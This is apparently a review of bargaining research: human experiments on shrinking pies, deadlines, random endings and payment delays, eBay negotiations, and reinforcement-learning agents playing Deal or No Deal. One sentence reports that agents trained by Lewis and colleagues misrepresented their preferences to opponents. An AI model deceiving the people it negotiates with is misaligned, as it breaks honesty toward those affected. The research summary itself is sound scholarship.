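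### Eight games with different pies

A shrinking pie makes it hard to tell whether people settle early because they are fair, because they are in a hurry, or because they see no reason to wait. In *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games*, Anderhub, Güth and Marchand (2002) used pies that shrank, grew, were largest in the middle or were smallest in the middle. Seventy participants, mostly economics and business students in Berlin, each played 48 games of at most three rounds.

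In half of the games, proposers could also declare an offer in round 1 or 2 final, so a refusal ended the game with nothing for either player. A selfish proposer would always use this power, so the first player would demand all but one point in round 1, even if the pie was about to triple. The table shows each player's predicted and average points, with the first player's points first. The averages include games without a deal.

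| Pie in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Early ultimatums | Predicted points | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | no | 19 and 11 | 14.0 and 12.8 |
| 30, 20, 10 | yes | 29 and 1 | 13.8 and 11.7 |
| 10, 20, 30 | no | 29 and 1 | 14.3 and 12.6 |
| 10, 20, 30 | yes | 9 and 1 | 12.0 and 10.5 |
| 10, 25, 10 | no | 10 and 15 | 10.3 and 12.4 |
| 10, 25, 10 | yes | 9 and 1 | 8.8 and 11.2 |
| 25, 10, 25 | no | 24 and 1 | 11.9 and 10.0 |
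| 25, 10, 25 | yes | 24 and 1 | 10.8 and 8.8 |

In all eight games, most pairs reached a deal when the pie was largest, and whoever proposed in that round kept 52 to 55 percent on average. Proposers declared only 2 percent of their round-1 offers final when the pie was growing, compared with 70 percent when it was shrinking. The final offers they made when it was shrinking were usually nearly even splits. Proposers seem to have used final offers more to press for a prompt agreement than to take a larger share.

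Still, pairs failed to reach a deal in 17.5 percent of the games with early ultimatums, compared with 6.5 percent of the others. A proposer who makes a final offer gives up the chance to correct a misjudgment in a later round.

With the growing pie, first players asked for about 80 percent of the 10 points in round 1, and responders almost always refused. The pairs then shared 30 points nearly evenly. Anderhub and colleagues interpret the low offers as a signal to wait for a better round. A higher offer made a refusal less likely only in the round with the largest pie. Low offers and refusals in these games were not always signs of greed or hostility, since both helped the players reach the best joint result.

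The researchers conclude that norms of fairness and efficiency guide people more than strategic calculation does. Their data support the claim about fairness better than the claim about efficiency, because a selfish first player who expects to split any pie evenly also does best to wait for the largest one. In the growing game with early ultimatums, first players could have made at most 9 or 10 points in round 1, but those who waited earned 12 on average. Players who wanted the largest total would therefore have behaved the same way as players who wanted half of the largest pie for themselves.

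### When waiting costs nothing

When the pie keeps its value and both players know which round is last, in theory the last proposer takes almost everything. Few experiments have tested this because, as Anderhub and colleagues note, researchers have almost always made players lose something by delaying. Their own game with pies of 25, 10 and 25 points comes close. The pie is the same size in rounds 1 and 3, and the first player proposes in both. In theory that player should get 24 points, if necessary by making an ultimatum in round 3.

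Without early ultimatums, pairs agreed in round 1 in 104 of 210 games and in round 3 in 80. The other 26 games ended with nothing, compared with 9 of 210 when the pie shrank steadily. Being able to wait without shrinking the pie therefore led many pairs to settle in the last round and more pairs to fail. But it did not lead to the lopsided ultimatum, since first players in round 3 asked for 14 of the 25 points on average, far fewer than 24.

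Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky (2001), in *Deadline Effects in Ultimatum Bargaining*, tested games in which waiting reduced the pie little or not at all. People bargained over 3 or 11 rounds for a pie that either stayed the same or lost only 10 percent of its value between the first round and the last. In some games the players took turns proposing, and in others the same player proposed every time. With a constant pie and a single proposer, theory predicts that being able to issue an ultimatum over several rounds will not change the split, and in the experiment it changed the split little. To avoid failed negotiations, the researchers recommended letting players take turns proposing and putting them under time pressure.

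Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, studied a game in which a proposer offers a responder part of 25 tokens. If the responder refuses, the proposer can raise the offer or end the game, leaving both with nothing. In theory, a deadline reverses which player gets nearly all the tokens. Without a deadline, a selfish proposer would always rather raise the offer than get nothing, so the responder should hold out for 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer 1.

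On average, responders accepted 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. The deadline helped the proposer, but it moved the split by only about a tenth of the pie instead of the predicted nine tenths. Many deals came right before the deadline. Proposers did better when they had a choice of two responders and a three-minute deadline. In the last five of the 25 games in this setting, the average accepted offer was 7.1 tokens.

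Proposers in this game behaved much like responders in an ultimatum game. They walked away with nothing in 13 percent of the games that had no deadline, usually after a responder had turned down an even split. They did not walk away when a responder refused 11 or less, but they did after about a fifth of the refusals of 13. Deadlines raised the failure rate to about 20 percent of games with the three-minute limit and 22 percent with the one-minute limit, although waiting until the final seconds cost the pairs nothing.

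## Experiments with people on random endings and late payment

A sum that shrinks after every refusal is easy to set up in a laboratory, but outside it delay usually hurts bargainers in other ways. While a buyer and a seller haggle over a house, another buyer may turn up, or the seller may have to wait another month for the money. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, suspect that people respond differently to a shrinking sum because it requires arithmetic, whereas most people understand waiting intuitively. If so, experiments with a real risk or a real wait might match the theory better.

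### Bargaining that can end by chance

In the 1990 discounting experiment by Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal, splits stayed close to even, and patient first players got smaller shares than impatient ones. The researchers also ran a version in which the money shrank much faster with delay. In theory, the first player should get 91 percent when the discount factors are 0.5 for the first player and 0.17 for the second, 55 percent when they are reversed, and 86 percent when both are 0.17.

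Zwick and Mak report that these predictions also failed, and that people did not move toward them with experience. A model in which both players earn the same amount of money predicted much better. It can also explain why patience seemed to hurt. Suppose Ana's factor is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and they agree in round 2. They earn equal money if Ana takes only 36 percent of the pie, since 36 × 0.9 and 64 × 0.5 both come to about 32. Her share keeps more of its value, so she needs less of the pie to match him.

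Zwick, Rapoport and Howard (1992), in *Two-Person Sequential Bargaining Behavior with Exogenous Breakdown*, replaced the shrinking of the money after each refusal with a chance that the game would end. A breakdown ends the game for both players, so this procedure cannot make one of them more patient than the other. For players who care only about expected money, the predicted split depends only on the chance that the game continues. The first proposer should get 53 percent if that chance is 9 in 10, 60 percent if it is 2 in 3, and 86 percent if it is 17 in 100.

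According to Zwick and Mak, the results with a random ending resembled those with discounting. They explained the earlier experiment by arguing that a weaker player resists an unequal split when refusing can remove the inequality. With discounting, repeated refusals push both payoffs toward zero. The explanation also fits this experiment, because a random ending reduces both payoffs to zero at once.

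Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* that the two procedures can still affect people differently. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet many times and may cooperate now so that they can keep cooperating later. How much the players cooperate should therefore depend on how much the future is worth, whether chance or discounting reduces its value.

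Fréchette and Yuksel compared four procedures. In the usual one, chance may end the game after any round. In two others, payoffs shrink over a fixed number of rounds, and then the game either continues with random ending or finishes with a coordination game that stands in for future play. In the fourth, participants play a block of rounds and learn only afterwards whether chance ended the game during the block. Any rounds after that ending don't count.

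Participants behaved as if the future mattered when the procedure included a random ending, but not otherwise, and they cooperated most under the usual random-ending procedure. At the same discount rate, they defected more when they expected longer games, although a player who maximizes expected money would treat these games alike. The finding doesn't transfer directly to bargaining, where a single agreement ends the game and there is no later cooperation to protect. But it is a reason to doubt that people will behave the same way if a researcher replaces a 10 percent ending probability with a discount factor of 0.9.

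### Practice in a game without a last round

In most experiments with discounting, participants played few games and learned little about what others had done. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, gave participants more games and more information. The pie still shrank after each refusal, but a coin toss decided who would make the next offer. The coin toss left the theory essentially unchanged, and players had to look only one step ahead.

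Binmore and Swierzbinski, two of the researchers, describe the experiment in an earlier paper, *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (2006). For every unit of money player 2 gave up, player 1 gained two, so the total was not fixed. For example, they could agree on 4 units each, or on 8 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, which is less equal but adds up to more.

If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and player 2 has 0.8, theory predicts a deal of 8 and 2. If they swap factors, it predicts 4 and 4. The researchers could therefore change whether theory predicted the equal or the unequal deal without changing which deals were available.

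Participants first played eight practice games against a computer, which steered them toward one of the two deals, 4 and 4 or 8 and 2. They then played sixteen games against other people, with a new opponent each time. Steering them toward 4 and 4 worked, but those steered toward 8 and 2 learned only that player 1 should get something over 7.

Participants who had practiced the unequal deal moved steadily toward the equal one when theory predicted it, but those who had practiced the equal deal hardly moved when theory predicted the unequal one. When participants had practiced a deal of 8 and 2 and theory also predicted it, deals stayed near 7 and 2.5. On average, opening proposals always reflected the proposer's advantage, so people did respond to strategy.

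Binmore and Swierzbinski claim support for Rubinstein's prediction in only some of the experiment's conditions. The model that best fit the data assumes that players act as if tomorrow will resemble today and are somewhat biased toward refusing inequitable offers. Zwick and Mak summarize the experiment more favorably to the theory, saying that players gradually adjusted until they were playing an exact equilibrium.

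Binmore and Swierzbinski argue that such results don't require people to care much about fairness. They assume that some players arrive with a habit, such as proposing 4 and 4, and may drop it each time someone refuses an offer. Selfish players then have a reason to follow the habit too. Suppose the discount factors are 0.8 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2, and each expects 4 on average. Player 1 can ask for 4.8, because a selfish player 2 would rather take 3.6 now than wait. But a player 2 with the habit refuses, which leaves player 1 with prospects worth 3.2. If more than half of the opponents have the habit, player 1 does better by asking for 4 than for 4.8.

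This shows how a few habits can influence many selfish players. But to make the model resemble the data, Binmore and Swierzbinski assumed that people are much more reluctant to drop the equal deal than the unequal one. An obvious explanation for that difference is that people like equal payoffs.

### Three ways to make delay costly

Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments*, compared three procedures using Ochs and Roth's 1989 design, which has two or three rounds and a separate discount factor for each player.

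Experimenters who shrink the pie after each rejected offer control the discount factors exactly, but they pay everyone at the end of the session, so a later agreement doesn't delay payment.

With effective discounting, a procedure the experimenters took from Kim and colleagues, the pie keeps its value and people bargain in a single session, but each refusal delays the payment of any later deal. A deal in round 2 pays a player with a weekly delay one week later and a player with a monthly delay one month later. Both players know the two delays, but neither knows how much the other minds waiting. The experimenters don't know either, so they have to measure it to work out what theory predicts.

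With bargaining delay, the players themselves wait between offers. A player who refuses an offer comes back a week later to continue. This is the most realistic of the three procedures and the hardest to control, because people may change their minds or not come back.

Heggedal and McKay ran the shrinking-pie and effective-discounting versions with 300 students in Oslo and Copenhagen. Each student played ten games, and the experimenters paid for one of them. To predict offers under effective discounting, they asked participants to choose between smaller payments now and larger ones later. On average, participants valued 100 a week away at 87 now, and 100 a month away at 84. Most of the drop came in the first week, which is hard to reconcile with a constant discount rate.

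The bargaining-delay version ran online with 100 people, who played five games at once, each over a $5 pie. Attrition was 42 percent in the three-round version and 53 percent in the two-round version. When someone dropped out, a computer answered in their place, based on how participants had behaved under effective discounting. Of all games, 69 percent ended in round 1 without any automatic answers.

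The table shows the average opening offer, as a percentage of the pie, and the share of these offers that responders refused. The third column gives each player's discount factor or delay per refusal, with the first proposer's value before the responder's.

| Procedure | Rounds | Cost of delay | Predicted offer | Average offer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking pie | 2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 40 | 42.3 | 12% |
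| Shrinking pie | 3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 16 | 43.4 | 13% |
| Shrinking pie | 2 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 60 | 45.4 | 23% |
| Effective discounting | 2 | week and month | 84 | 46.4 | 28% |
| Effective discounting | 3 | week and month | 11 | 44.5 | 36% |
| Effective discounting | 2 | week and week | 87 | 49.5 | 36% |
| Bargaining delay | 2 | week and week | 89 | 45.6 | 29–36% |
| Bargaining delay | 3 | week and week | 10 | 44.4 | 29–36% |

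The number of rounds made almost no difference to offers. Under effective discounting, a third round should have lowered the offer from 84 to 11, because the first proposer then also makes the last offer, but the average fell by only 2 points. Under bargaining delay it fell by 1 point, compared with a predicted fall of about 80, and with a shrinking pie it rose slightly. Heggedal and McKay found no reliable difference under any procedure with any of the four statistical tests they used. People who had to wait seem to have paid no more attention to the last round than people whose pie shrank.

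Changing the responder's patience had a small effect on offers. They rose by about 3 points when the responder's discount factor went from 0.4 to 0.6, and by about 3 points when the responder's delay went from a month to a week. In each case, the difference was reliable in two of the four tests.

These two increases are the same size, but theory predicts 20 points in the shrinking-pie game and only 3 or 4 in the other. By this measure, people responded to the responder's delay about as strongly as the theory predicts, but they responded far too weakly to the shrinking pie. The match with theory on delay may be partly luck, because the prediction depends on imprecise measurements of patience and the offers were far from the predicted 84 and 87.

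Responders refused about a third of the opening offers when payment came late, about twice as many as with a shrinking pie. Heggedal and McKay suggest that players were unsure how patient their opponents were. A simpler possible explanation is that responders lost less by refusing when payment was late. They lost only 13 to 16 percent of a share when payment came a week or a month later, but at least 40 percent in these shrinking-pie games. Within the shrinking-pie games, responders refused more often when they lost 40 percent than when they lost 60, which fits this explanation, although differences within a procedure were not statistically reliable. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to shrink the pie by only as much as a week's delay reduces its value.

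### Letting one player wait less than the other

Kim and colleagues, who devised effective discounting, used it to test whether patience brings any bargaining power. Their paper, earlier versions of which were titled *Bargaining and Time Preferences*, reports an experiment with 348 students at the University of California, Irvine. Pairs divided $50 by alternating offers, with no last round and a 25 percent chance that the game would end after each refusal.

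The researchers assigned the delays at random rather than looking for patient and impatient people, who might also differ in other ways. They told both players about the delays. In the main version, each refusal postponed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month. A deal in round 3, after two refusals, paid one player two weeks later and the other two months later. A deal in round 1 paid both immediately, through a payment app.

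The first proposer was chosen at random, so the researchers could compare weekly players who proposed first to monthly opponents with monthly players who proposed first to weekly ones. Weekly players asked for 54.1 percent on average and monthly players for 52.1 percent, and the gap grew to about 3 points in the last five of the ten games. Weekly players were also much less likely to propose an even split. The difference was statistically very clear, and it supports the prediction that a player who waits less has more bargaining power.

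The size of the effect is less impressive. If these students had valued late money as Heggedal and McKay's participants did, theory would predict that weekly players ask for about 66 percent and monthly players for about 60 percent, but about half of all proposals were exactly even. Asking for more than half did not clearly raise earnings either. Given how often responders accepted even offers from weekly players, a weekly player who always made them could have expected at least $23.88 per game. Weekly players earned $23.76 on average, not counting the cost of late payment.

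All players in this experiment also faced the 25 percent risk of a random ending. If delay had carried no other penalty, the first proposer's share would have been 57 percent in theory. Across all versions, first proposers asked for 53 percent, so they used some of their advantage. Responders accepted about three quarters of the opening offers, and agreements took 1.3 rounds on average. Between 8 and 11 percent of games ended by chance before the players agreed. Selfish players who knew each other's preferences would have lost no games this way.

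### Testing for present bias

A present-biased responder accepts a smaller offer when the money would come immediately. Kim and colleagues tested whether bargainers exploit this. In their experiment, each refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, and one player in each pair also had to wait an extra week for any payment, including one agreed in round 1.

Constant discounting predicts the same demands from both players, because an extra week on every payment changes nothing. Present bias predicts that the player with the extra wait will ask for more. Players with the extra week did ask for more, 53.3 percent compared with 51.9 percent, a small but statistically clear difference. They also refused even splits 8 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

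A fairness norm could produce the same result. If Ana gets $25 today and Ben gets $25 next week, the split is not quite equal, and Ben might ask for compensation. Kim and colleagues reply that fair-minded players who got paid today should then often have offered more than half. Players paid today did so in only 9 percent of their offers in the first five games and 4 percent in the last five. Fairness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it, because some players may apply a norm only when it favors them.

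In another version of the experiment, both the weekly and the monthly player had to wait an extra week for any payment, and both asked for 53.2 percent on average. Constant discounting and the usual model of present bias both predict that the weekly player would still have an advantage. The researchers suspect that the extra delay made the difference between the players less noticeable. The weekly player's advantage reappears among proposers who asked for more than half.

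Comparisons between versions also fit a gradual decline in impatience better than the usual model, in which people discount only the first delay more heavily. Kim and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because participants in different versions may have learned different things during the session.

### Why one study finds an effect of patience and the other barely does

Heggedal and McKay and Kim and colleagues found similar effects of delay. In both experiments, replacing a monthly delay with a weekly one moved proposals by 2 or 3 points in the predicted direction. Heggedal and McKay conclude that all three procedures give similar results, with offers near an even split, while Kim and colleagues conclude that patience is a significant source of bargaining power. Kim and colleagues regard Heggedal and McKay's study as a replication of their own.

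Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistical test. Heggedal and McKay rely mainly on the average offers of groups of ten participants who played among themselves. With five groups per version, this test can miss a difference of 3 points. Kim and colleagues compare the whole distribution of proposals. Heggedal and McKay also ran that test, and it showed a clear effect of the responder's delay. Group averages are the more cautious measure because participants who have played each other are not independent.

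The games also differ in whose delay changes. Heggedal and McKay changed only the responder's delay, while in Kim and colleagues' comparison the proposer and the responder swap delays, so both changes push demands in the same direction. The known last round matters too. In the two-round games with a late payment, the first proposer should in theory offer well over 80 percent. People who think an even split is generous enough won't go that far, so offers that start at 46 percent have little room to rise. Without a known last round, the predicted proposer share is somewhat above half, and people are willing to move a few points toward it.

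An earlier experiment had a more negative result. As Kim and colleagues describe it, Manzini measured each participant's discount factor in 2001 and told the first proposer what the opponent's was. Participants who agreed immediately were paid the next day, and those who agreed later were paid a month later. Opening offers were almost unrelated to the discount factors.

Kim and colleagues found something similar when they measured the patience of some of their participants after the bargaining. People who discounted less asked for slightly more, but the relationship was almost never statistically reliable. The publicly assigned delays affected proposals more clearly than personal patience did. Perhaps people respond to a delay that both sides can see, such as "your money comes in a week and mine in a month", and not to how patient the other person is.

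### Millions of negotiations on eBay

Laboratory players know the size of the pie and usually have only minutes to divide it. Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings. On these listings the seller names a price but invites buyers to offer less, and may accept, refuse or counter each offer. Each side can make only a few offers.

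About a third of these negotiations ended in immediate agreement, which the theory with full information predicts for all of them. The rest ended in a later deal or none. By comparison, Kim and colleagues' students accepted three quarters of opening offers. The difference is not surprising, since eBay buyers don't know the lowest price a seller would take and sellers don't know the most a buyer would pay. Models in which players lack this information can account for delays and failures.

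They cannot explain everything that Backus and colleagues observed. Buyers and sellers often conceded gradually, in response to each other's concessions, and some bargained for several rounds without agreeing. People also tended to propose and accept prices halfway between the two most recent offers, a habit that Keniston and colleagues have since found in other real negotiations.

A price halfway between two offers need not divide the gains equally, even if it looks fair. Suppose a seller lists a camera at 100, a buyer offers 60, and they settle at 80. If the seller would have accepted 50 and the buyer would have paid up to 85, the seller gains 30 and the buyer only 5, because the buyer's opening offer was too high. Researchers see the offers but not these limits, so they cannot tell whether meeting in the middle was generous, naive or a clever way to profit from a high list price.

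Backus and colleagues find that buyers and sellers with more bargaining power and better alternatives got better prices. Evidence that patience helps is weaker. Kim and colleagues describe the existing field evidence as indirect and at best weakly favorable to the theory. Nobody randomly assigns patience on eBay, so researchers have to infer it from other behavior, and people who seem patient may also be richer, more experienced or less interested in the item.

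Such a negotiation also combines several forces that an experimenter can separate. While a buyer waits for an answer, someone else may buy the camera, which works like a random ending. The buyer may find another camera for sale, which is an outside option, and may want to use one this weekend, which is impatience. Any of these, or a wish to be reasonable, could explain why the buyer quickly accepts a counteroffer of 80. A seller who refuses 60 may be patient or stubborn, or may have paid 70 for the camera.

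## Tests of agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers who train a program to bargain have an advantage over those who study eBay sellers, because they choose the program's goal. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent plays a game many times, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. If the agent's only reward is its own points, neither kindness nor anger can explain how it plays. Researchers can also change a rule, train the agent again and compare the results. However, an agent may still play oddly because it has had too little practice.

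### Deal or No Deal

Much of this research uses Deal or No Deal, a game that Lewis and colleagues published in 2017. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot, McKee and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which two players divide a pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has a private value for each kind of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every kind is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind is worth something to both. On each turn, a player accepts the other's latest proposal or makes a new one. If they never agree, both get nothing.

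Suppose the pool is one book, two hats and three balls. Ana values the book at 1, a hat at 3 and a ball at 1. Ben values the book at 4, a hat at 0 and a ball at 2. If Ana takes the hats and Ben takes the rest, she gets 6 and he gets 10. If they swap shares, she gets 4 and he gets 0. Neither can see the other's values, so each has to work out which split is good from what the other asks for.

Lewis and colleagues had players negotiate in ordinary language. Researchers still train language models on the game, as in *IB-RL* (2026) and *Iterative Policy Optimization*. Most of the agents described below exchange only proposals.

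### Why the game is only similar to an ultimatum

If delay doesn't reduce the value of a sum of money and both players know that Ben makes the last offer, he should keep almost all of it. In Deal or No Deal, he first has to guess what Ana would accept. Suppose that with the same pool, Ben values a hat at 3 and the book and each ball at 1. He would give up the least by leaving Ana the book or a ball, but if she values only hats, she has no reason to accept. To be sure that she gains something, he has to leave her one item of each kind, which means giving up 5 of his 10 points.

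Earlier offers can help him. If Ana has asked for the hats in every round, he can leave her one hat, which lowers his score by only 3. So early rounds matter even when delay carries no penalty, and players may have a reason to mislead each other. According to Chang's *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agents that Lewis and colleagues trained did misrepresent what they wanted.

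How much a buyer's early answer reveals depends on how much value a deal loses with delay. Suppose a seller doesn't know whether a buyer values a camera at 200 or at 100, and each round of delay halves the value of a deal. The seller asks for 150 and, if the buyer refuses, for 100. A buyer who values the camera at 200 gains 50 by accepting now. Waiting would gain him 100, but that is worth only 50 today, so he may as well accept. A refusal then suggests that the buyer values the camera at 100. If deals lost no value with delay, both types of buyer would refuse, and the seller would learn nothing.

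*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) solves a game of this type with a learning algorithm and a discount factor of 0.5. In theory, the seller should open with the high price only if at least half of the buyers have the high value. The learned strategy almost never opened with the high price when 40 percent or fewer of the buyers had the high value. At 45 percent it opened with the high price about a fifth of the time, although the low price is still better in theory.

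### Seventeen strategies in two settings

In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Zun Li and Michael Wellman compared 17 strategies for Deal or No Deal in the two settings mentioned earlier. The first allows up to ten rounds with no random ending and no discounting, so waiting does not reduce a deal's value. The second allows up to thirty rounds with an ending probability of 0.125 and a discount factor of 0.935, so each refusal reduces a deal's expected value by about 18 percent.

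Fourteen of the strategies come from methods for training neural networks. Some methods train an agent against itself, and others train it against a collection of earlier agents. Five of the resulting strategies also simulate 200 continuations of the game before each move. One method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), trains an agent against partners of different skill levels, and other researchers had used it to make agents that work well with people.

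The other three strategies are fixed rules. "Soft" accepts every offer, and proposes a random split if it goes first. "Tough" never accepts an offer, and always demands a split worth the full 10 points to itself. The last picks its moves at random.

Training with the same method twice can produce agents that behave differently, so Li and Wellman ran each training method ten times. They estimated the payoffs for every pairing from 20,000 games. They treated the choice among the 17 strategies as a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a mix of strategies against which none of the 17 earns more than the mix itself. If there were several equilibria, they used the one that spread its weight most evenly.

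A strategy's regret is how much less it earns against this mix than the best of the 17 strategies does. Li and Wellman prefer regret to a plain average over all opponents because an agent can raise its average by beating weak ones. In the ten-round setting, for example, FCP had the highest regret of all the trained methods, although its average payoff was higher than that of four others. A strategy with zero regret does at least as well against the mix as the other 16, but one outside the set could still do better.

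The Nash bargaining score here is the strategy's payoff against the equilibrium mix multiplied by the mix's payoff against it.

The table gives both measures for seven of the strategies. G-Search-R-NaD, the strongest, combines training against itself with looking ahead during play. NFSP trains an agent to respond to its own average past play, and MAPPO trains both players with one shared network.

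| Strategy | Regret, ten-round setting | Regret, thirty-round setting | Nash score, ten-round setting | Nash score, thirty-round setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Search-R-NaD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| NFSP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 36.5 | 39.2 |
| MAPPO | 0.72 | 1.14 | 32.8 | 31.9 |
| FCP | 1.12 | 0.36 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| Soft | 3.19 | 1.92 | 27.0 | 36.0 |
| Tough | 1.80 | 4.54 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Random | 4.27 | 4.16 | 12.0 | 12.6 |

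The same four strategies had the lowest regret in both the ten-round and thirty-round settings, in the same order, and three of them look ahead during play. The order of the other strategies changed a good deal, with FCP moving from fourteenth place to sixth. Tough did better than Soft in the ten-round setting but worse than random play in the thirty-round setting.

Li and Wellman suggest that FCP improved because its agents agree often, which helps when the rules reward early deals. They may be right, but NFSP's regret also halved, and they do not describe its agents as especially likely to agree.

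Strategies with low regret also tended to have high Nash scores, partly because a strategy's own payoff enters both measures. Still, an agent could have earned a lot by leaving its opponent very little, and the strongest agents did not do this.

### How Tough earned points when waiting was free

The best Nash scores are close to 6.6 × 6.6 in both settings, so the equilibrium mix earns an estimated 6.6 points against itself. Tough's regret of 1.80 in the ten-round setting therefore means it earned about 4.8. Tough gets either 10 points or nothing, so its opponents must have given in to it in a little under half of the games.

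This is about what we would expect from an ultimatum. In half of the games Tough makes the last offer, and the opponent must accept it to get anything. In the other half the opponent makes the last offer, Tough refuses, and both get nothing.

A large payoff gap between the player who makes the last offer and the other player would be direct evidence of an ultimatum. Li and Wellman average their results over who goes first, so such a gap would not appear in them.

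### Three rules changed at once

The two settings differ in the number of rounds, the ending probability and the discount factor, so the comparison cannot show which difference hurt Tough or helped FCP. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in a test of language models, where removing discounting from the instructions changed several things at once.

A few more settings would separate the effects:

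| Added setting | Compare with | Difference it would show |
|---|---|---|
| (30, 0, 1) | (10, 0, 1) | Longer horizon |
| (30, 0.125, 1) | (30, 0, 1) | Random ending |
| (30, 0, 0.935) | (30, 0, 1) | Discounting |
| (30, 0.182, 1) | (30, 0, 0.818) | Random ending instead of discounting, with the same expected loss |

In theory, lengthening the game from 10 to 30 rounds should matter least, because both numbers are even and so the same player makes the last offer. An agent that maximizes its average points should play the same way with discounting as with a random ending. But a random ending cuts most long games short, so the agent gets little practice in late rounds. Discounting doesn't limit how often it can practice them, though the rewards there are small.

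Newer studies with similar games have not filled this gap. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) studies how to learn good strategies from a fixed set of recorded games, and uses a limit of ten rounds with a discount factor of 0.99. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) also uses 0.99, with five rounds in which each player has a turn. Neither game can end at random, and neither study varies the discount factor. With so little discounting, the player who makes the last offer keeps most of the advantage. If two selfish players divided a simple pie through ten alternating offers with a factor of 0.99, the first proposer would get only 5 percent.

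Konicki and colleagues show that empty threats matter in training. Their method repeatedly computes an equilibrium among the agents it has so far and trains new agents against it. The agents approached equilibrium faster when the method used subgame-perfect equilibria instead of ordinary Nash equilibria, at least with well-chosen settings. One explanation they offer is that an equilibrium resting on empty threats is easy to exploit, so agents learn less by training against it.

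### Changing only the risk of a breakdown

Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré (2003), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation Processes by Evolutionary Simulation*, ran the missing comparison for random endings two decades earlier, with simpler agents. Each agent was a list of offers and minimum acceptable payoffs, one for every round. The researchers kept the agents that earned most, made slightly altered copies of them, and repeated this for many generations, instead of using reinforcement learning.

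The agents divided two things at once. One player gave the first a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, and the other player had the opposite weights. If each took all of what they valued more, both got 0.7. The game had up to ten rounds and no discounting, and both players got nothing if bargaining broke down.

With no risk of breakdown, about 80 percent of deals came in the last round after 1,000 generations. The last proposer took nearly everything, and only about 0.1 percent of negotiations failed. With a 30 percent risk of breakdown after each refusal, about 75 percent of deals came in the first round, and between 1 and 10 percent of negotiations failed. Since nothing else changed, the random ending must have caused the early agreement.

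It also made the total larger. An agent that takes everything gets 1 and leaves 0, for a total of 1. With no last round and a small risk that the game ends early, the predicted payoffs are about 0.71 for the first proposer and 0.68 for the other player, a total of almost 1.4. A larger risk is not better. At 30 percent, the predicted payoffs are about 0.77 and 0.54, because a responder who may never get to make a counteroffer has to accept less.

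With a 5 percent risk, the evolved agents were closer to the theory for an unlimited game than to the theory for their own ten rounds. They didn't reason backward from the deadline, and they had little experience of it because they mostly agreed in the first few rounds. Gerding and colleagues also found that the lopsided last offer can depend on how well the agents have learned. It disappeared when they raised the number of things to divide from two to eight, and came back only after they enlarged each population from 25 agents to 100. Moderate last offers may therefore mean that the agents are undertrained rather than fair.

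### Shrinking and growing pies

Chang varied only the discount factor. Copies of an agent played each other for up to 20 rounds, and each offer was either an even split or 90 percent for the proposer. With a factor of 0.9, the agents learned to settle near the first round. With a factor of 1.3, which makes the pie grow by 30 percent per round, they learned to keep bargaining for almost 20 rounds, by which time the pie was about 146 times its original size.

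Chang describes this waiting as cooperation, but selfish players would wait just as long. Chang compares it with the centipede game, in which either player can end play at any time by taking the larger share, so selfish players should stop at once. In bargaining, nobody can take a share without the other's consent. Suppose Ben will make the last offer, when the pie is 146. He can expect to get 131 from a selfish Ana, more than the whole pie of 112 one round earlier, so he refuses everything until the last round.

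By the end of the game with the growing pie, 47 percent of one agent's offers were lopsided and 53 percent were even. A selfish proposer facing a selfish responder should always offer the lopsided split. An even split is better for the proposer only if responders refuse more than four in nine lopsided offers.

Another experiment shows how such refusals can arise during training. Two networks bargained over three things with a discount factor of 0.95. One made offers and the other accepted or refused them. The responding network accepted small shares at first, but later in training it began to let negotiations fail, which penalized both networks, and the proposing network then raised its offers. Chang calls the refusals a non-credible threat, since refusing leaves the responder worse off in that game.

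Training, however, consists of many games, and a refusal that loses points in one can change what the other network offers in thousands of later ones. An agent rewarded only for its own points can therefore learn to refuse unfair offers. We might attribute the same behavior in a person to anger or a sense of justice.

### An uncertain last turn and a shared reward

Cao and colleagues, who set a random limit on the number of turns, found that selfish agents, rewarded only for their own points, learned to divide the items so that both got roughly equal shares of what the pool was worth to them. The agents made concessions, and later proposals were better for the pair than earlier ones. When the agents could send both proposals and free-form messages, they took 3.4 turns on average, so much of the bargaining happened before the limit could end a game.

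Cao and colleagues also trained "prosocial" agents, which were rewarded with the sum of both players' points. When agents could communicate only through messages, prosocial pairs got 99 percent of the best possible total and selfish pairs got 75 percent. The prosocial agents used their messages to find out who valued what, while the selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol. When agents could communicate through both proposals and messages, the gap was smaller, with prosocial pairs getting 92 percent and selfish pairs 87 percent.

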